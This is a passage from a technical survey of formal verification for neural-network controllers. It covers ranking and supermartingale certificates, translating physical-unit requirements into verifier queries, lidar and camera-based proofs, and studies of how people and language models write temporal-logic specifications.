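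The solution is to require progress only at certain steps. V must never rise, and it must fall whenever the cell is free and the robot has not yet arrived. Let V again be the distance to the desk. It stays at 3 however long the robot waits, and falls to 2 when the robot moves. V can fall at most nine times, so the robot must arrive if the cell is free infinitely often.

In *Neural Model Checking*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024) use this idea for every LTL formula. They translate the *negation* of the formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that accepts a trace if it can pass through marked states infinitely often while reading it. The traces it accepts are those that violate the formula. They then look for a function V of the system's state and the automaton's state that never rises and that falls at every step from a marked state. Since V can't fall for ever, no run of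 the system can violate the formula.

Their example is a buffer that holds up to seven packets. It fills completely, then empties completely, and repeats. The requirement is G F full ∧ G F empty. A violation means that from some moment on, the buffer is never full again or never empty again. The automaton has a marked state for each case, and it can stay in the "never full again" state only while the buffer isn't full. These are the values of V for that state:

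| Packets in the buffer | 0 | 1 | … | 6 | 7 | 6 | … | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V for "never full again" | 8 | 7 | … | 2 | 1 | 14 | … | 9 | 8 | 7 |

V is one more than the number of steps until the buffer is next full. It jumps from 1 to 14 just after the buffer is full, but this doesn't break the rule because the automaton can't take that step. This lets a certificate handle a goal that the system must reach repeatedly.

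Giacobbe and colleagues represented V with small networks, usually with hidden layers of 8 and 5 neurons, and tested the method on 194 problems from circuit design. With a limit of five hours per problem, it solved 180. The better of two commercial tools solved 156, and the better of two academic ones solved 117. Training usually took less than five minutes, and checking took most of the time. The method failed on all ten problems from one design, a video controller, because training got stuck.

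These circuits have finitely many states, and none contains a learned controller. For a robot, each query would also have to include the controller's network and a model of the surroundings. The results therefore show that the method works for general temporal formulas, but not how large a neural controller it can handle.

### When arrival depends on chance

The corridor robot that chooses at random in front of the shut door backs away nine times in ten and otherwise moves into cell 5. It doesn't reach cell 5 on every possible trace, so it has no ordinary ranking function for reaching that cell. However, it is enough for V to fall *on average*.

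Let V be 0 in cell 5, 19 in cell 4 and 20 in cell 3. From cell 4, the expected next value is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 0 = 18, which is 1 less than 19. From cell 3, the robot always moves to cell 4, so V falls from 20 to 19. The robot therefore reaches cell 5 with probability 1, and takes 19 steps on average from cell 4. V is a *supermartingale*, a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value.

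Abate uses the term *neural proofs* for a general method that covers both deterministic and random systems. A neural proof consists of a proof rule, which lists conditions on a function that imply the required temporal property, and a certificate, which is a neural network that satisfies those conditions. A learner fits the network to sampled states, and a solver checks it over all states and returns any counterexamples, much as in the spacecraft study. Abate lists known rules for reaching a goal, returning to it infinitely often, eventually staying in it, and reaching it while avoiding unsafe states.

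The most general rules cover *reactivity*. A basic reactivity property holds when a run visits a set A only finitely often or visits a set B infinitely often. The strong fairness requirement for a lift, G F call ⇒ G F served, has this form. Any LTL formula can be expressed as a combination of such properties by running an automaton alongside the system.

Until recently, the practical rules for reactivity were incomplete, so a system could satisfy a reactivity property without having a certificate. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate and Ichtchenko, 2026) proves that, for systems whose states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, a certificate exists for every reactivity property satisfied with probability 1. The method divides the property into simpler obligations to reach certain regions or stay within them.

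One example shows why the simple rule isn't enough. A gambler starts with one dollar and wins or loses a dollar on each toss of a fair coin. Once in debt, the gambler can keep borrowing, but the coin becomes slightly unfavourable. The gambler is certain to fall into debt, but the expected number of tosses before this happens is infinite. No certificate can fall by a fixed average amount per toss, because that would make the expected number of tosses finite.

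The gambler is also certain to end up permanently in debt. If the chance of winning a bet while in debt is 45%, a gambler who owes one dollar has an 82% chance of ever getting out of debt. Each fall into debt therefore has an 18% chance of being permanent, and the gambler will eventually have a fall that is.

A robot's position is a real number, and real-valued states can't be numbered in this way. Abate and Ichtchenko's division into simpler obligations still works for such states, but their complete certificates do not yet extend to them. Knowing that a certificate exists also doesn't give a practical way to find one.

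*Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) gives certificates that bound the probability of satisfying an omega-regular property when that probability may be less than 1. Its algorithms construct these certificates automatically if polynomial inequalities can describe both the system and its controller. *Control Closure Certificates* (2025) combines conditions for sets that a run visits finitely often with separate conditions for sets it visits infinitely often, and uses the combined conditions to construct controllers.

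### Certificates for larger or unknown systems

*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) addresses systems whose equations of motion are unknown. It estimates the equations from recorded data, then trains and verifies a neural controller together with a neural Lyapunov function. The guarantee holds for the real system only if the proof accounts for errors in the estimated equations.

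Language models can now propose certificates too. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a formula for the certificate and, where necessary, a formula for the controller. Automatic solvers checked each condition. If the solvers couldn't settle a condition, a language model tried to prove it in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In one example, a solver timed out on a condition containing a cosine, and the third attempt at a Lean proof succeeded.

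The system found and verified certificates for 81 of 105 problems, including 22 for which the solvers alone could not complete the proof. The problems concern stability, safety and staying within a set of states, and do not include general temporal formulas. Only 25 of them have five or more state variables. The example controller consists of two formulas of the form −x/(1 + x²), which is much simpler than a neural network.

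## How are obstacles and surroundings described in terms of a network's inputs?

The docking proofs concern a network that receives the spacecraft's exact position and velocity. Most robots have to work from sensor readings, which software usually rescales before they reach the network. People state requirements in metres, speeds and objects, while a verifier handles only the numbers that enter and leave the network. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) use the term *embedding gap* for the lack of a practical way to connect the two.

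### From metres to network inputs

Three functions lead from the real world to an action. An *embedding* e turns real quantities, such as a distance in metres, into network inputs. The network f turns inputs into outputs, and an *unembedding* u turns the outputs into an action. The whole controller computes u(f(e(x))), and a proof about the machine needs three lemmas:

1. Any controller that meets a certain requirement in real units keeps the whole system safe.
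2. Any network that meets a certain requirement on its raw inputs and outputs, combined with e and u, gives a controller that meets the requirement in real units.
3. This particular network meets the requirement on raw inputs and outputs.

Proof assistants such as Rocq and Lean work well for the first lemma and neural-network verifiers work well for the third, but neither is well suited to the second.

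Daggitt and colleagues illustrate this with a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, in a crosswind. The wind speed changes by at most 1 per step, and a sensor measures the distance from the centre of the road with an error of at most 0.25 metres. The network receives the present reading x and the previous one x′, and outputs a change c in the car's sideways velocity. The car must never leave the road. The requirement on the controller is

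if |x| ≤ 3.25 and |x′| ≤ 3.25, then |c + 2x − x′| < 1.25.

This requirement is enough to keep the car on the road. Suppose first that there are no sensor errors or changes in the wind. The last step moved the car from x′ to x, so without a correction the next step would take it to 2x − x′, and choosing c = −(2x − x′) would bring it to the centre. The requirement says c must be less than 1.25 from that value. A change in the wind can add 1 to the car's distance from the centre, and the errors in the two readings can add 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. The car therefore ends up less than 3 metres from the centre, which is still on the road. The next reading is again at most 3.25, so the same argument applies to every later step.

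The network doesn't receive x, however. It receives n = (x + 4)/8, which maps the range from −4 to 4 metres onto the range from 0 to 1. The bounds of ±3.25 metres become 0.09375 and 0.90625. Substituting x = 8n − 4 and x′ = 8n′ − 4 turns the requirement on the output into

2.75 < c + 16n − 8n′ < 5.25.

The verifier then needs two queries, one searching for an output that makes the middle expression 2.75 or less, and one for 5.25 or more.

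None of these numbers appears in the original requirement, so mistakes are hard to spot. Suppose the car's software divides by 10 instead of 8. A reading of 3.25 metres then reaches the network as 0.725, which corresponds to 1.8 metres in the proof. The verifier would still return UNSAT, because the query doesn't include that software.

Some inputs encode yes-or-no facts, such as 0 for a shut door and 1 for an open one. The exact condition on such an input is "0 or 1", but every "or" adds cases to check. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) reports that users commonly allow the whole range from 0 to 1 instead. A proof over that range is still valid, but the verifier may return a counterexample in which the input is 0.97, which represents neither a shut door nor an open one.

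### Writing the requirement once

Engineers often write the same requirement three times, for training, for the verifier and for the proof about the rest of the system, and can only judge informally whether the versions agree. In the Vehicle language they write it once, in metres, together with the embedding. The compiler then translates it for each purpose:

- **Training.** The compiler produces a loss function, a number that measures how badly the network violates the requirement. In one of the available translations, a value of 1.75 that should be at most 1.25 costs 0.5. Training lowers this penalty but doesn't guarantee that the network meets the requirement everywhere.
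- **Verification.** The compiler rewrites the requirement in terms of raw inputs and outputs and sends the queries to Marabou. It converts any counterexample back into metres.
- **Proof.** The compiler writes the requirement as a statement in the proof assistant Agda, where the user proves the first lemma. The network is too large to represent in Agda, so Agda relies on a stored record of Marabou's answers, which includes a fingerprint of the network file. If somebody retrains the network, the fingerprint no longer matches and the Agda proof fails until the verifier has run again.

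Daggitt and colleagues proved that the loss function and the queries correspond to the original requirement, but they have not proved the export to Agda correct. The Agda proofs also depend on Marabou being correct, and Vehicle treats the network's numbers as exact. Vehicle can only check requirements that Marabou can handle, so constraints must be linear, and a requirement can't nest "for every" and "there is", as in "for every obstacle there is a speed at which the network turns away".

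### What the standard query format allows

VNN-LIB, the standard format for verification queries, long lacked the variables needed to state many requirements. Version 1.0 had variables only for the inputs and outputs of one network. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2024), in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, give an example that we can read as two cars driving towards each other at speeds a and b. The network receives the sum of the speeds, x₀ = a + b, and their difference, x₁ = a − b. The requirement applies when both speeds are positive.

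General-purpose logic solvers let the user add a and b as extra variables. VNN-LIB does not, because many verifiers propagate bounds from a network's inputs to its outputs and cannot handle other variables. The user therefore has to solve the equations for a and b, which gives a = (x₀ + x₁)/2 and b = (x₀ − x₁)/2, and write the condition as x₀ + x₁ > 0 and x₀ − x₁ > 0.

Vehicle's compiler now automatically translates properties written in physical units into queries on a network's inputs. It translated all ten ACAS Xu properties into 42 queries in about half a second. But it can handle only conversions that its algebra solver can invert. A linear solver can't invert the formula for a lidar reading, d/cos θ, if both the distance d and the angle θ vary.

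Version 1.0 also had no way to use a network twice, so users who wanted to check two successive decisions merged the copies into a single file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the verifier then can't share bounds between the copies, and that it checks a different file from the one that runs on the machine. In version 2.0, a query can declare several networks, mark one as identical to another and relate their variables.

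Two steps of the car in the crosswind show how this works. Let n₀ and n₁ be the first two rescaled readings, and c₁ the first copy's output. With a steady wind and a perfect sensor, the third reading would be 2n₁ − n₀ + c₁/8. The wind and the sensor errors can shift it by up to 2 metres, or 0.25 after rescaling. The query therefore gives n₁ and n₂ to the second copy and requires

−0.25 ≤ n₂ − (2n₁ − n₀ + c₁/8) ≤ 0.25.

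Every variable in version 2.0 still belongs to a declared network, and the format still has no "for every" quantifier. A user could presumably add an extra variable by declaring a trivial second network and using its input, but this would work only with verifiers that accept several networks, which the standard does not require tools to do.

### Readings that follow from geometry

Surroundings are easiest to describe when the network's inputs are a few measured quantities. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft, so a range for each input describes a set of encounters.

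Lidar readings depend on the robot's position and its surroundings. On the Turtlebot, the readings could shift from one sensor to the next only because the robot turned on the spot. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) uses a map to cover forward motion as well. Suppose a wall lies along the line x = 5 and a beam leaves the robot at 30° to the x-axis. From a position with x-coordinate p, the beam's length is (5 − p)/cos 30°, or 5.77 − 1.155p. A verifier can use this linear formula, but only while the beam hits that wall.

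Sun and colleagues find where the formula changes by drawing a line backwards from every obstacle corner along each beam's direction. When the robot crosses one of these lines, a beam passes a corner and hits a different edge. The lines divide the floor into regions. Within each region, every beam hits the same edge, so all readings are linear in the robot's position. A solver works out which regions the robot might enter next. The method traces these moves backwards from the obstacles, as Bak and Tran did from collisions, to find starting regions that are safe for unlimited time.

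The result applies to one map with straight-edged obstacles. The robot's motion must be linear, and its lidar must always face the same way, as on a drone that moves without turning. If the robot turns, the angle in the cosine changes and the formula is no longer linear.

### The racing car and the missing beams

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, studied a vehicle that turns and compared their proofs with the behaviour of a physical car. A small racing car drove through hallways with right-angled corners at up to 2.4 metres per second, and its network steered using lidar alone. The car had to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds, which is long enough to take one corner.

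Beams almost parallel to a wall make this difficult because their readings change a lot with small changes in the car's heading. If the wall is 1 metre to the side, a beam at 15° to it measures 3.86 metres. If the heading is uncertain by 1° either way, the reading can be anywhere from 3.63 to 4.13 metres, whereas the reading of a beam pointing straight at the wall changes by less than a millimetre. Near a corner, a beam may also hit either of two walls, and the tool has to follow both possibilities.

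The car's lidar has 1,081 beams. The team trained twelve networks that used only 21 of them, and the tool Verisig verified ten. It had to divide the car's 20-centimetre range of starting positions into pieces of 0.5 centimetres or less, and for one of the smaller networks each piece took about 79 minutes. Of the two networks that used 41 beams, Verisig verified only one, and for 2 of that network's 100 pieces it had no answer after 24 hours. It verified neither of the two that used 61 beams. Analysing the networks took only about a tenth of the computing time, so faster network verifiers would not help much.

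Each of the twelve controllers then drove the real car ten times in a hallway of the same dimensions with most reflective surfaces covered, and ten times in the hallway as it was. These are the runs in which the car did not hit a wall:

| Controllers | Reflective surfaces covered | Hallway unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Ten verified | 90 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| Two not verified | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

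The verified controllers crashed because the lidar model assumes that every beam returns. When a shiny surface deflects a beam, the reading looks as if nothing is there. One verified controller crashed in all ten runs in the unchanged hallway, while one that Verisig could not verify completed eight.

Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification is strongly correlated with safe behaviour when the surroundings resemble the model. The table supports a weaker conclusion, because although the model is fairly accurate when beams return, the two unverified controllers did as well as the others in the covered hallway. How easily a controller passed verification may be more informative. The seven that passed with pieces of 0.5 centimetres completed 52 of 70 runs in the unchanged hallway, compared with 20 of 50 for the other five. However, six of those seven were trained with the same algorithm,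 which may be the real cause of the difference.

The team reproduced the crashes in simulation by deleting five beams near the corner, but could not train a network that handled the missing beams.

### When the input is a picture

A lidar reading can be predicted from a map using geometry, but there is no formula for which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. Even an 8-by-16-pixel greyscale image with 256 shades has about 10³⁰⁸ possible versions, nearly all of them noise. Katz, Corso and colleagues used images of this size to steer an aircraft along a runway in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021). Stating the precondition directly would have required them to define which arrays look like a runway.

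One team trained an image generator that takes four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two extra numbers. The extra numbers account for other variation, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible. Connecting the generator to the controller gives a single network with these four inputs, which existing tools can check. The team proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards the centre for every picture the generator can produce.

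That proof doesn't cover other pictures. To estimate how much this matters, Katz and colleagues calculated how far each training picture is from the nearest one the generator can make. But the training pictures came from a flight simulator and showed 200 metres of a single runway, so a small distance would be little evidence that the generator can closely match pictures taken in rain or at another airport.

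The extra numbers also have no physical meaning, so it is unclear what conditions a range of them covers. According to *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), training encourages variety in the pictures produced from these numbers, while verification needs a tight set of pictures. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaces them with physical quantities such as lighting, so a proof covers a stated range of conditions. Its generator has up to 130 times fewer parameters than earlier ones and matches unseen simulator pictures more closely. The method lets the lighting change independently at every step, which keeps the proof valid but may cause false alarms.

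They also tested their verification method on the emergency-braking problem that CLIPPER had only partly solved. The method resolved every cell of distances and speeds with the older generator and greyscale pictures, and over 80% with the new generator and colour pictures. Resolved cells include those in which the method found a collision, so these figures don't show how often the car is safe.

### Bounding the error instead of the picture

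Another approach leaves images out of the proof. Many systems use a network to estimate the machine's state from an image, then choose an action based on that estimate. If the estimate is always within a known distance of the true state, the proof only has to cover errors up to that distance.

In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) applied this to a taxiing aircraft. For each state, their method calculates how close the worst sequence of errors can bring the system to failure. They measured the estimator's errors on simulated runway pictures and widened the assumed error bounds until safety no longer held. An aircraft that starts on the centre line stays on the runway for 20 seconds if the errors remain within bounds that include 99.68% of those measured.

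If errors are independent, there is a 47% chance that at least one of 200 estimates (20 seconds at ten pictures a second) falls outside the bounds. The proof no longer applies after one such estimate, though a single bad estimate probably won't take the aircraft off the runway. The analysis can also improve the design. With bounds that include 99.7% of the errors, the original controller was unsafe, but the team found other settings that stayed safe.

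Error bounds can vary with the situation. In a second example, a lunar rover's position error along each axis grows by 0.1 metres for every second it drives in the dark and resets when it turns on its headlights. Lin and colleagues computed how long the rover can safely leave the lights off in each state. For a similar rover, a rival tool, NNV 2.0, left a set of possibly unsafe states 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as theirs, so it would have raised many more false alarms.

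A *contract* for the perception component states such a bound as a condition, for example "in daylight, the estimated gap is at most 2 metres too large". Engineers can then prove the controller safe for any perception component that satisfies the contract. The braking car needed a gap of 54.35 metres to accelerate while travelling at 20 m/s, so under this contract it must wait until the estimated gap is at least 56.35 metres. For the car in the crosswind, the contract limits the sensor error to 0.25 metres, which is the largest error the proof allows. With an error of 0.3 metres, the distances add up to 3.15 metres, and the proof no longer shows that the car stays on the road.

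A contract divides the work, but engineers still have to check that the camera's network satisfies it. Doing so for all real images brings back the original problem, so they have to rely on tests or an image generator.

### How much to assume about the surroundings

Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a specification should cover only inputs the network can receive in operation, but that in most cases nobody can define that set precisely. Engineers therefore have to choose a set that includes impossible inputs, omits possible ones, or both. Including impossible inputs leads to false alarms, as when the Turtlebot's query let every lidar reading vary independently, but an engineer can examine a false alarm and see that the situation is impossible. If the set omits possible inputs, an UNSAT result looks like any other, and engineers may discover the mistake only when the machine crashes.

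The racing car's missing beams show how difficult the choice can be. A proof could allow any 5 of the 21 beams to fail, but there are 20,349 such combinations. Requiring the five failed beams to be adjacent reduces this to 17 combinations, but excludes failures caused by two shiny surfaces on opposite sides of the hallway. Letting every beam read anything from the true distance up to the maximum range avoids listing combinations, but it also allows a scan that shows no walls, and no controller can steer safely with that.

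## How can people tell whether a formula says what they meant?

An UNSAT answer proves the requirement in the query, even if the engineer meant a different one. The verifier cannot check whether the two match, because the intention exists only in someone's head or in an English document. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ordinary software, in which the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, because it doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input.

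### How a correct proof can support the wrong conclusion

Suppose a driverless car must pull over whenever it hears a siren, written G (siren ⇒ F stopped). If the traffic model contains no emergency vehicles, *siren* is never true and every controller satisfies the formula *vacuously*, including one that would ignore an ambulance. The same can happen in a query about a single decision. If a typo makes the bounds in the precondition contradict each other, no input satisfies them, and the verifier returns UNSAT for any network.

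A formula can also leave out a hazard. A robot that satisfies G (obstacle ahead ⇒ ¬forward) won't drive into what is in front of it, but it may still reverse into somebody. Sometimes the formal language can't fully express the requirement. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a method for checking dialysis-machine requirements with formulas that can refer only to the current state. These formulas can only approximate "the blood pump stops and remains stopped", so a pump that stops and later restarts might pass.

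Other formulas forbid too much. Under G ¬cross_line, a car may never cross the centre line, so it has to wait behind a broken-down lorry even when the other lane is empty. Two reasonable rules can also conflict. G (red ⇒ ¬move) keeps the car still at a red light, and G (siren behind ⇒ move) requires it to move out of an ambulance's way. If an ambulance comes up behind the car at a red light, the car must break one of the rules.

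Finally, an English word may have several meanings. One translation of "Wait until the light is green" is *wait* U *green*, which requires the light to turn green eventually. A car that waits forever at a light that never turns green violates this formula, although most people would probably say that the car followed the instruction. The *weak until*, (wait U green) ∨ G wait, allows this case. Neither formula requires the car to drive off when the light turns green, because *wait* may stay true afterwards.

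### How far is a safe distance?

Virginia's traffic code forbids drivers to follow another vehicle more closely than is "reasonable and prudent", given the speeds, the traffic and the state of the road. A court can apply that standard after an accident, but a verifier needs a number. In temporal logic, the rule might start as

G (following ⇒ gap ≥ d),

which leaves somebody to define d.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model that researchers at the company Mobileye published in 2017, calculates d from a worst case. The car in front, travelling at speed v, brakes at its maximum rate b. The car behind, travelling at speed w, needs ρ seconds to respond and may accelerate at rate a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least c. The distance it needs is

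d = wρ + aρ²/2 + (w + aρ)²/(2c) − v²/(2b),

or zero if this is negative. The first three terms are the same as for the car that approached a stationary obstacle, and the last is the distance the front car covers while it stops. Here are some results for two cars at 20 m/s, with a = 2 m/s² and b = 8 m/s².

| Response time ρ | Braking of the car behind, c | Safe distance d |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 12.8 m |
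| 0.5 s | 5 m/s² | 29.4 m |
| 1 s | 5 m/s² | 44.4 m |

The common advice to stay two seconds behind gives a distance of 40 metres. The Virginia rule doesn't specify any of these numbers, so a car following at 35 metres keeps a safe distance under two rows of the table but not under the third.

The formula assumes that the front car brakes to a stop. If that car hits a stationary lorry instead, it stops almost at once, and the car behind needs up to 54.35 metres even with the middle row's assumptions. The designer also has to decide what should happen when another car cuts in 10 metres ahead. G (following ⇒ gap ≥ d) becomes false at that moment, although the driver behind has done nothing wrong. The designer could allow three seconds to restore the gap. RSS instead gives the car behind ρ seconds to react once the gap is too short, then requires it to brake at a rate of at least c until the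 gap is safe again.

Checking the formula against recorded traffic can expose such gaps. If most drivers violate it, the required distance may be too long, or the designer may have forgotten about cars that cut in. But people do tailgate, so someone still has to look at the individual violations.

### Can people judge a formula by reading it?

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, began their research after a talk on robot planning. The speaker's short introduction to LTL contained a mistake, and neither the speaker nor an audience with some knowledge of LTL noticed it. They then tested students from a university logic course and 29 researchers who had used LTL before. These are the shares of wrong answers:

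| Task | 57 students, 2021 | 29 researchers, 2021 | 11 students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Put an English sentence into LTL | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Writing formulas was harder than reading them, and a mistake in writing ends up in the specification. The most common error was leaving out "always". For example, *pedestrian* ⇒ *stop* applies only to the first step of the trace, while G (pedestrian ⇒ stop) applies throughout. About half of the 2021 class also took "until" to mean weak until. The paper itself misreads a formula that some students wrote about a red lamp. It describes (G red) U ¬red as impossible to satisfy, but by the usual definition the formula is true whenever the lamp is off at the start.

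Besides translating a sentence into a specification, an engineer has to judge whether everything the specification allows is acceptable. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested this on 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. In a simple grid game, the blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without meeting an opponent. Participants saw a map and a signal temporal logic specification, and had to say whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win. If not, they had to say whether no plan satisfied it or some plans that satisfied it would lose.

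The average score was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the specifications were valid, so somebody who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to answer "valid", and they were wrong more often than right on specifications that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Participants familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

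Replacing the symbols with English text made no significant difference to the scores, although people preferred the English, so the notation was probably not the main difficulty.

If people stop too early, making them work through examples might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, where 55 people played a similar game and could answer only "valid" or "invalid". A control group simply answered. Two other groups had to draw three winning routes that the specification allowed before they could answer "valid", or one losing route that it allowed before they could answer "invalid". For one of these groups, software rejected any route that violated the specification.

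The control group scored 62% and the other two groups scored 66% and 67%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The groups that drew routes took about twice as long. Random guessing would give 50% here, so these scores are not directly comparable with the 45% in the earlier study.

The method was flawed because finding three winning routes is very weak evidence that no losing one exists. One participant more usefully imagined a robot that was trying to get caught, and so looked for the worst behaviour the specification allowed, as a verifier does.

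Both studies used small artificial games and single sessions, and most participants were not specialists. A computer could also have solved these problems, because "blue wins" is easy to formalise. Hurley and colleagues used that goal to stand for intentions that are harder to write down, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists". People would probably find such intentions harder to check, but neither experiment tested this.

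### Can language models write the formulas?

Language models now make few syntax errors when they write temporal logic, but they get the meaning wrong much more often. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents. Each model translated each requirement five times, producing 450 formulas in total. About three quarters were correct, ranging from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. Only two formulas had syntax errors, while 32 left out part of the requirement and 23 could be true when the requirement was violated.

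One requirement allowed manual override except under two special conditions. With *e* and *h* for these conditions and *p* for "override is permitted", a typical wrong answer was

G ((automatic ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) ⇒ X p).

This formula requires the system to permit override in normal conditions. When *e* or *h* is true, the left side is false, so the formula is satisfied even if the system permits override. A correct version needs something like G ((e ∨ h) ⇒ ¬p). Only 17% of the translations of this requirement were right.

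Much stronger models have since replaced these six, so current models can probably do better than 83%. Two other studies used smaller models, which a company can run on its own computers. *LTLGuard* (2026) adds grammar constraints and relevant examples to small open models. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) trains a model using feedback from an LTL checker, which rewards formulas that are satisfiable and not trivially true.

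| System | Well-formed | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb and Ochoa, six general models | over 99% | 75% |
| *LTLGuard*, Mistral-Nemo-12B | 93% | 67% |
| *LTLGuard*, Mistral-7B | 93% | 39% |
| Quansah and Bonnah | at least 86% | 28% |

The test sets differ, so the rows don't rank the systems. But in every row, far more formulas are well-formed than correct.

A formula usually counts as correct if it is logically equivalent to a reference formula, but the reference can itself be doubtful. *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) examined four common test sets. In one, 76 of the 100 test items also appeared in the training data. In two others, the English was often ambiguous. For example, "First go to A, then proceed to B and stay there" might or might not allow a visit to B before A. The reference formulas allowed it, but Saha and colleagues argue that this would make the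 word "first" pointless. Removing such sentences, almost a third of the two sets, raised the accuracy of ordinary prompting on one set from 76.5% to 97.4%. Many of the apparent mistakes were therefore disagreements about English, which a better model can't resolve if the sentence doesn't determine the answer.

Scores can also overstate how well a system translates. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) points out that the older tests, on which systems had near-perfect scores, measured only whether the logic was right, not whether each proposition referred to the right thing in a new environment. For example, a formula about *door* is no use if the robot's software connects that word to the wrong door.

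Signal temporal logic has similar problems. In *ReasonSTL* (2026), one error was to move an "if … then" outside the scope of "always". For example, G (rain ⇒ slow), where G means "always", requires the car to be slow whenever it rains. Moving the "if … then" outside gives (G rain) ⇒ (G slow), which requires the car to be slow only if it rains for the entire journey.

### A whole traffic code

Real rules are longer than the sentences in most tests. Saha and colleagues applied their method, NeuroSTAR, to 108 sections of the Virginia driving code, averaging 273 words each. They used a version of LTL for finite traces, where "eventually" means before the trace ends. Two language models, each run at two randomness settings, produced four formulas per section. All four had the same meaning for only 25% of the sections, compared with 87% for a test set of short robot instructions.

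NeuroSTAR uses these disagreements by converting the formulas into finite automata and computing traces that one formula accepts and another rejects. For "first A, then B", one such trace is B, A, B, B, B. A language model then judges whether the trace fits the English text, and the generators revise their formulas. The generators converged for 107 of the 108 sections, though one of the resulting formulas was trivially true.

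No reference formulas existed, so people reviewed one shortest violating trace for each of the other 106 formulas. In 89 cases, or 84%, most reviewers agreed that the trace broke the law, so at least 17 formulas are doubtful. The other 89 may also be wrong, because a formula that prohibits only one of five illegal acts would pass this test.

The test can miss problems like the one in the section on emergency vehicles. Drivers must pull over "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit", which NeuroSTAR translated using F. A car that pulls over at the last step of its journey satisfies F, even if an ambulance was stuck behind it for half an hour. The formula does handle "until" well, using the weak version, which requires the car to stay where it is until the emergency vehicle has passed but doesn't assume that the vehicle will pass.

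### What the available checks can miss

People can often judge example traces more easily than formulas. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a robot that must pick up an object and deliver it. The user accepts a trace in which the delivery follows the pickup and rejects one in which both happen at the same step. Each answer eliminates every formula that contradicts it, and the program then asks about traces on which the remaining formulas disagree. This lets it start with millions of candidates. But if the only propositions are *pickup* and *deliver*, no trace will show the robot hitting somebody on the way. A mistaken answer can also eliminate the correct formula.

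Automatic checks can catch formulas that are always true or always false. In Quansah and Bonnah's results, 86% of formulas passed this test but only 28% matched the reference, so about two thirds of those that passed had a different meaning. The siren formula would also pass, because it is vacuous only in a model without sirens. An engineer can detect this problem by checking whether the trigger ever occurs in the model. For a query about a network, the engineer can instead delete the condition on the outputs and run the verifier again. If it still returns UNSAT, no input satisfies the precondition, and the original proof showed nothing about the network's outputs. Passing this check doesn't show that the model includes the dangerous cases, because the trigger may occur only in harmless ones.

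Consistency checks usually look for one trace that satisfies all the rules together. The rules about red lights and ambulances pass because in some traces no ambulance ever arrives at a red light. Finding the conflict requires testing whether the rules are realizable, meaning that some controller can satisfy them whatever its surroundings do.

Another check translates the formula back into English. In the tool by Amster and colleagues, one language model describes the formal specification without being shown the original requirement, so it can't simply repeat the requirement's wording. A second model then compares the description with the requirement. One test used 362 pairs of an English requirement and a specification in the language Dafny, derived from 62 small programs. All 182 faulty specifications had passed Dafny's own verifier. The tool caught 94.5% of the faulty pairs and wrongly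 flagged about 8% of the sound ones, while a single model given both texts at once wrongly flagged 20%. With the strongest model, the tool had almost no advantage over a well-instructed single model. The tests did not include temporal logic.

Seeing the query in a readable form also helps. Cordeiro and colleagues note that a robustness requirement for an image classifier takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines in the older VNN-LIB format. Users of that format must also negate the requirement by hand.

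Reviewing counterexamples is the most direct way to check whether a rule is too strict. For ACAS Xu, engineers looked at 35 violations of one property and decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable. When a rule is too weak, the verifier returns UNSAT and there are no counterexamples to review. Engineers can instead test the specification on deliberately bad controllers, such as a robot that never moves or one that reverses without looking. If a bad controller passes, the specification is missing a requirement. This method finds only the omissions that somebody thought to test for.

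### Is specification the main bottleneck?

Hurley and colleagues quote the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who wrote that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, not from errors in implementing them. If that also holds for learned controllers, faster verifiers will prevent few accidents, because most will come from requirements that nobody wrote down.

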